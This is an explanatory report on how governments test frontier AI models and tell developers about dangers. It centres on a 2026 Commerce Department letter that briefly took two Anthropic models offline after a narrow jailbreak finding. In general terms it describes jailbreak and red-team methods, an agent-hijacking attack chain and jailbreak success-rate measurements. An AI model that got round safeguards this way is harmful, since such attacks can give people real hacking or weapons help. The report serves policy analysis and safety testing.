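# How a government should tell an AI developer that its model is dangerous

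## How governments test AI models and report back to developers

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's protections against such uses hold up. When the results are bad, a government body has to tell the developer. Any such official message is a *notice*, whatever its legal force, and the factual conclusion in it is a *finding*. In 2025 government testers sent notices privately to company engineers, who treated them much like bug reports. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Secretary took two models of the developer Anthropic offline, and people outside the field began to argue about how a government should write a notice.

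### What the tests measure

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could seriously help a person cause grave harm, or that could cause such harm itself. One example is skill at breaking into computers. Developers seldom try to remove such abilities outright because they are also useful, as when a model finds a hole in a program and helps the program's owner close it. Developers instead add *safeguards*, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that read the conversation and block parts of it, and limits on who gets access. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting the model to answer despite its safeguards. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works across a wide range of forbidden tasks and *narrow* otherwise.

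A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. A simple example comes from computer-security contests. The testers build a practice server with a known hole in its software and hide a secret phrase behind it. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the phrase. If the model returns the phrase, it got in, so grading requires no judgment. The testers repeat the attempt, because the same model may succeed on one try and fail on the next, and then move on to harder servers.

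Suppose a model gets into 12 out of 40 servers. If the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, a better setup might have raised the score to 20. Testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence of safety. Testers also need a *baseline* to compare the score with. If a free model from last year gets into 11 of the same servers, the new one adds little to the existing danger. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards for these tests, because a model that refuses every request scores zero regardless of its abilities. The score therefore doesn't yet show what an ordinary user could do with the model.

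In a separate test of the safeguards, specialists (a *red team*) leave the model's protections in place and try to talk or trick it into giving forbidden help. Finding a jailbreak proves that one exists, but if they find none, another team, or the same team with more time, might still find one.

### Who does the testing

Britain tests AI models through the AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks, and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Developers take part voluntarily and can withhold a model from testing before release. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find problems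 after a release, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would send back feedback on safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National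 Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of these agreements. A CAISI report is therefore an *advisory notice*, which the recipient may lawfully decline to follow. (A *binding notice* is one that it is illegal to disregard.) CAISI has expertise but little power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as having only a peripheral role in the administration's 2026 decisions to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials have also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised with the White House.

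An executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, a formal role in June 2026. The NSA's tests are secret. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal basis than any of these bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows it to obtain information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, if necessary, demand measures.

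### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for frontier models (Federal Register, 2026).

The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests models for "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not cover biological weapons. As the order is worded, the benchmark measures what a model can do and does not account for safeguards, so a model could score above the threshold even if its developer has excellent filters.

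The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The drafting is loose. Read strictly, it has the director determine only the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to rule on individual models as well. It objects that one office then both writes the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can decline the program but "can't decline the label", in a post quoted in Breaking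 Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

Governments have reason to keep their test tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks, and a collection of hard hacking problems might be of some use to hackers. These risks give governments much less reason to hide a model's score from the company that developed it.

The order also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on conditions that protect its secrets, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days run before the release to those partners, not before the public release, as some summaries say. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before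 the planned signing. Breaking Defense reported that the White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because he thought companies could now comply without delaying new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a review may be too short to identify the risks and that a major developer may decline to take part. Under Section 3, none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory license.

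The order tells the agencies to run the benchmark while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Breaking Defense took this to mean that developers may or may not hear about the results. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer, no list of what an assessment must include and no procedure for answering one. Section 5 excludes any enforceable right, as executive orders routinely do, so a company could not rely on the order to sue for its own score. In practice, the agencies could still decide that sharing is nearly always appropriate.

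The finished framework may fill these gaps, but hardly anyone outside the government and the participating companies can check. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3, 2026 that the framework was final but gave no details. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the contents. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on the organization's behalf, describes a framework for certain models whose developers do not release their code. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation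 framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says revealed the framework "very partly".

On October 30 the government refused to release the core documents. It listed 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. So the government does write to developers under this system, but the list doesn't show whether it also writes to them about its test results. In early December 2026 the framework was still unpublished.

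### Private reports in 2025

Routine reporting is easier to study because two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published an account on September 12, 2025 of their work with CAISI and the UK institute.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) begins with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. A CAISI team found two security flaws in it. The team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

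CAISI's change of mind matters as much as the quick repair. If CAISI had notified OpenAI after its first look, it would have described two flaws that seemed to have no practical importance. The notice it did send was based on a working demonstration with a success rate, which left OpenAI little to dispute. The repair may also have been quick partly because the attack was a chain that included conventional software flaws, and breaking one link can be enough to stop such an attack.

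The UK institute's work with OpenAI was slower and more repetitive. From May 2025 its red team tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team tested them again. They met about once a week. By the time GPT-5 came out in August, the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI had responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger overall. A universal jailbreak now required sophisticated methods, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban their account before they finished.

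OpenAI, however, had switched off bans for the testers. It had also given them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. Real attackers would have had none of this, so a statement like "we found a universal jailbreak" can be true but mislead readers who don't know the test conditions. The finding should therefore describe the access, even though it was a legitimate way to help the team find weaknesses faster than an outsider could.

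Anthropic gave both institutes similar help. The institutes tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, and could see the filters' scores as they refined their attacks. In critical phases the teams were in touch daily, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the institutes reported. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that exploit but left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took, but the restructuring almost certainly took more than a day.

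Both accounts come from the companies, which chose the examples. The government side published much less, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to the companies' own posts. Neither company describes a report it disputed or a flaw it chose not to fix, though it would be surprising if there were none. The cases were also relatively easy, because the testers could demonstrate the faults and nobody was asking the developer to withdraw a product.

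### What a notice has to settle

Weekly meetings can make up for a badly written report, because engineers can ask about any finding they do not understand. A formal letter may have to be clear enough to understand without a follow-up conversation.

A developer needs to know whether the testers found that its model can do something dangerous, that its safeguards fail, or both. A benchmark like the NSA's could support only the claim about capability, and even that claim needs a baseline. As evidence, the developer might get the full record of the test, a summary, or, if the test is classified, perhaps nothing beyond the verdict. It also needs to know how sure the testers are and how much effort they made. CAISI, for example, reached opposite conclusions about the same two flaws before and after further work.

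The government must also make clear whether the notice is advice or an order, and under what law it is issued. Timing matters because a developer can change an unreleased model without cutting off any users. It also matters who else reads the notice, because they could use a full description of a jailbreak to carry it out. The developer needs to know what *remediation* (action to remove or reduce the danger) would be enough, and who will issue the *close-out*, the formal statement that the matter is resolved. Even the quickest case of 2025 is unclear on this, since OpenAI reports that it fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a business day but does not say whether CAISI tested the repair.

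## The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export control law to send Anthropic a binding notice about its two newest models. Both were offline within hours. The department relaxed the notice in a second letter on June 26 and withdrew it in a third on June 30.

### The release and Amazon's warning

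The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. The system is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model only to selected organizations, in a program called Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers could attack it. On June 9 it released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

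Sources on Anthropic's side of the dispute say the government knew about the release in advance. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told officials about it several times and that they did not object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

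Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Herrera and Nolan (2026), also describes a quarrel about foreign access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

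The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of access to its models. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Cai and Haslett's (2026) Politico article, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, says instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were a concern. At least five other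 companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

### Two accounts of June 12

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. Officials say they then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and one told Axios that the conversations began early that day. Digital Today, summarizing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone only after about an hour and a quarter, and that three calls followed. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico quotation in which another official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, the White House adviser, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic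 to fix the vulnerability or pull the model and that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's side describes a much shorter warning. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. A source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable as a threat. In the calls that followed, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could produce the same results. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

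Much of the two accounts is compatible. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., but the letter didn't arrive until 5:21, so the two sides had more than four hours to talk after the call that Anthropic describes. An official could reasonably call that hours of asking. The accounts conflict about the morning, when officials say the talks were already under way. A phone log would settle this, but neither side appears to have published one, and most of the people quoted are anonymous.

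Anthropic also does not seem to deny that it kept the models online when officials asked it to remove them, but it disputes that the request was justified. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". That may be true, but 90 minutes is very little time to verify an oral warning and withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

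The complaint about "verbal evidence" also needs some qualification, because Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. The same statement says that Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive, and Amazon had already told it about the bypass. But Anthropic still had to guess that the jailbreak was the government's concern, because nobody had given it the government's reasons in writing.

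### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Lutnick had phoned on Trump's instructions to say it was coming.

The letter was legally an "is informed" letter. American export rules normally work through published lists and definitions of what companies may not send abroad without a license. With an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, instead privately tells one company that it now needs a license for something, with immediate effect. BIS can do this without first publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

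Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The risk named in the letter was therefore *diversion*, meaning that the models could reach a foreign military's intelligence service.

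From then on, Anthropic needed an individual license to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including in the United States. The letter explained how to apply through the bureau's online portal and warned of criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or canceling it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

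News reports disagree about whether the letter gave a reason. Reuters reported that the letter warned of diversion to military intelligence users. A Bloomberg story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair, because the letter named a category of risk, as the regulation requires, but gave no facts to show that these models posed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

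The letter contained almost no finding, so Anthropic had to infer that a jailbreak was the issue. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training a better filter, but to stop diversion it might have to vet its customers, and a company that read only the letter could sensibly have started with vetting. A foreign intelligence service could exploit a jailbreak, which would link the two problems, but the letter did not make that connection. Commerce may have framed the problem as one of foreign access partly because of the earlier quarrel over the South Korean company. The choice of law may be a simpler explanation, since an export control letter has to be about exports.

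### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter's legal basis was contested from the start. People who use Fable over the internet send requests and receive answers, but they can't reach the servers that hold its *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had told companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

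One argument available to Commerce was that *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, could make access a slow way of acquiring the technology. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers might qualify as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But the letter controlled the models as a whole, not any particular kind of answer.

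The order's scope was also odd, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries but the order covered foreign persons of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some factual support to the fear of foreign military use, but calls a worldwide requirement imposed for that reason unprecedented. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

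### How a bar on foreign nationals became a shutdown

The letter did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. On paper, Americans could have continued to use both models.

The difficulty came from the *deemed export* doctrine, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore have missed a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and needlessly cut off an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship or residence status, and it says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With the order already in force and criminal penalties attached, Anthropic cut off all users, who lost Fable at about 10 p.m.

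The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the letter's license requirement was meant to force a shutdown that the letter never mentioned. Anthropic's source says that the 1 p.m. call had included an explicit demand for a takedown, in which case the call was clearer than the letter. A customer or a member of Congress who read the letter later could not have told whether the global shutdown was its purpose or an accident.

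### Two weeks of repairs

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns about Fable had led to the controls. Sacks wrote that the problem was serious but should be easy to resolve, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

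The US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already solved everything. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, and the company made more. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts could both be true, since a safeguard can be very strong in general and still miss one technique. CAISI has not published its assessment, so readers cannot check either side's summary of it.

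The repair, a new classifier, blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable passes those requests to an older model. Anthropic accepted this drawback even though it maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no capability that other models lacked. That claim is disputed, and the answer depends on which baseline is used for comparison.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

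The second letter went to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had a leading role in the technical talks. It removed the license requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, Annex A, and to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable remained in place.

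Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if the worry was who could use the model, because Commerce could approve the recipients of Mythos by name, but it seems backward if the danger was a jailbreak of Fable. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" without identifying them. He also cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter as reserving the right to alter the list "at any time".

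On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The letter records that the company had agreed to do the following, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports:

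- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to a New York Times story by Frenkel and Swanson.

The letter is a close-out in that it ends the license requirement. But the commitments, as reported, have no numbers or deadlines, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. "Circumstances change" could cover almost anything, including a new jailbreak. The commitment on future models also goes well beyond the problem that started the dispute. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), seems accurate.

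The same day, Anthropic published its own, longer set of promises. It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research. These promises are more specific than the commitments reported from Lutnick's letter, but it is unclear how far Commerce relied on them. By September Lutnick was satisfied, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They've done what we asked."

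### Twelve questions from Congress

On June 18, while both models were still offline, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions and asked for answers by June 26 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, at a House budget hearing on July 14. His prepared statement did not mention Anthropic, but members asked about the case, and S&P Global (2026) reported the answers.

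In some of the 12 questions, about legal authority, the members asked for every law that Commerce relied on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process used for licenses. That describes how such letters usually work but doesn't explain why the 2018 act's process would not apply to a letter that cited the act.

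Other questions were about what facts supported the finding of a military intelligence risk, who had tested the models, and whether other models, including ones still freely available, had the same capability. Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was CAISI's job. The timing makes Kessler's answers hard to assess. Jassy raised the jailbreak on June 11 and the letter went out the next afternoon, so any new test would have taken about a day at most. The government could have relied on its tests from before the release, but according to the person close to Anthropic, those had ended in approval. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, but offered no test results.

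The members also asked when and through what channel officials first raised their concerns with the developer, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the formal order. The public still has only the competing accounts of June 12.

Four questions covered the criteria for canceling the requirement, for restoring public access and for granting a license, and who would decide. Part of this later became clear. Lutnick signed the letters, and the US official says that various agency heads approved Anthropic's changes one after another. The June 30 letter shows what the government accepted from Anthropic, but another developer could not tell from it how good a safeguard has to be.

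The last question was whether other developers should expect similar letters or a general rule from Commerce. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler expected the government to develop more rules and called the restrictions a step toward objective standards across government. Kessler also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, although the order describes that path as voluntary.

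In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, five senators asked the administration many of the same questions. They wrote that the June 12 directive had cited "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", and they asked what process lets a company see the case against it, offer technical evidence and appeal. Unlike the House members, they also asked what law would allow officials to tell a developer, perhaps informally, to change a model or face export controls, and how the government records what it asks for. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

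## What the notice says is wrong with the model

A government that calls a model dangerous may mean any of four things: that the model can do something harmful, that users can get it to do so despite its safeguards, that someone is likely enough to do serious harm this way to justify action, or that the developer has broken a rule or one of its own promises. The developer can't sensibly answer a notice without knowing which one the government means. In June 2026, for example, Commerce wrote about diversion to foreign militaries, officials talked about a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things.

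### Four claims and how to test them

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do X | A demonstration that other testers can repeat, usually with safeguards off | The result does not repeat, or the test measures something easier than X | Add safeguards, limit access, protect the weights from theft |
| Safeguard failure: users can get X anyway | A jailbreak that works on the version people actually use | The jailbreak fails on that version, or yields only material the developer never meant to block | Repair the safeguard, or limit access until the repair works |
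| Likely harm: someone will probably do serious damage with X | Evidence about who wants X, what stops them now and how much the model helps | Attackers can do X as easily without the model, or lack something else they need | Anything that reduces the harm, including better protection of the targets |
| Breach: the developer broke a rule or commitment | The text of the rule and a record of what the developer did | The rule does not apply, or the developer complied | Do what the rule requires |

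A capability claim is usually the easiest to test, provided the test measures the right thing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes reviewers checking whether a hacking contest measures real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. The finding should also specify the kind of user it assumes. Developers' thresholds often leave unclear whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), and testers who overlook the expert may underestimate the risk.

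A claim of safeguard failure has the opposite problem, because in a weak sense it is true of nearly every model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes all models as vulnerable in principle. A useful finding therefore includes how hard the jailbreak was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. The testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000.

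The notice should be equally careful with success rates. The security startup Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time. They aren't really independent, and the developer might ban the account first, but a single-attempt rate can still make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests plotting successes against the number of attempts.

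Likely harm is the hardest to establish because most of the evidence is outside the model. A government would need to know something about attackers and their targets, and the best remedy may not involve the developer. CNAS suggests, for instance, that the government could help secure the computer systems attackers are likely to target.

A developer can breach its own safety policy with a harmless model. According to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, these policies usually include capability thresholds and a commitment to stop deployment if a model gains a capability before the safeguards for it are ready. A breach may be difficult to prove because the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* points out.

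Google had a dispute of this kind in early 2026. Its policy called for new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google told the newsletter the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the newsletter suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google's internal records would presumably show whether it had, but more testing of the model's abilities would not.

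### The baseline argument

Anthropic's main defense in June was a comparison with other models. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Attackers can already get other models that do X.
2. If so, this model adds little danger.
3. A restriction is worth its cost only if it removes a fair amount of danger.

It follows that restricting this model is not worthwhile. This argument responds to a claim of likely harm. It doesn't refute a claim that the safeguards failed, so a developer who accepts every premise may still need to repair a filter.

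Anthropic had test results for the first premise. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

These results are good evidence about the tasks in the report, but they leave some doubt about whether the comparison was fair. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model got or how much the testers told it about where to look. Spotting a flaw in a file someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program. It also matters whether the rival models had their ordinary safeguards on, because an attacker had no need to jailbreak Fable if GPT-5.5 would find these flaws for any customer.

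The administration official who told Axios that other models fell short of Mythos was comparing them with the full abilities of the underlying system, while Anthropic was comparing them with what one jailbreak had brought out of it. Both could be right. To connect the two comparisons, someone would have to show that the same jailbreak, or a slight variation on it, could bring out much more than Amazon had obtained, and neither side has published a test of that.

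The second premise is weaker than it looks because two models that "can do X" may require very different amounts of effort to do it. Suppose an old model finds a certain flaw once in 50 attempts, among dozens of false alarms, and a new one finds it nearly every time. Both can find the flaw, but only an expert could tell the old model's one correct answer from the false alarms. An attacker could also search thousands of programs with the new model, when searching more than a few was impractical with the old one. A fair comparison has to include the success rate, the false alarms, the cost and the skill of the user.

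Small increases in risk also accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. A developer using a post-AI baseline compares each new model with a more dangerous predecessor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs without anyone detecting it. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month, for a total of 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year.

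Developers have a reason to prefer the moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the British research organization GovAI, describes provisions in some companies' safety policies that let them relax their protections once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. A government can use both baselines and tell the developer how the model compares with the best alternative on sale and with a skilled person using the tools of 2023.

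The third premise depends on whether anyone can still restrict the alternatives. If the other models run on their developers' servers, the government could send notices to all of those developers, and the baseline argument is then a reason to treat them alike. But anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can effectively withdraw a model's weights once they are published, though companies can quickly withdraw hosted models. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If K2.7's weights are public too, that comparison supports Anthropic's case more strongly than all the comparisons with hosted models, because no American order could have taken K2.7 away from attackers.

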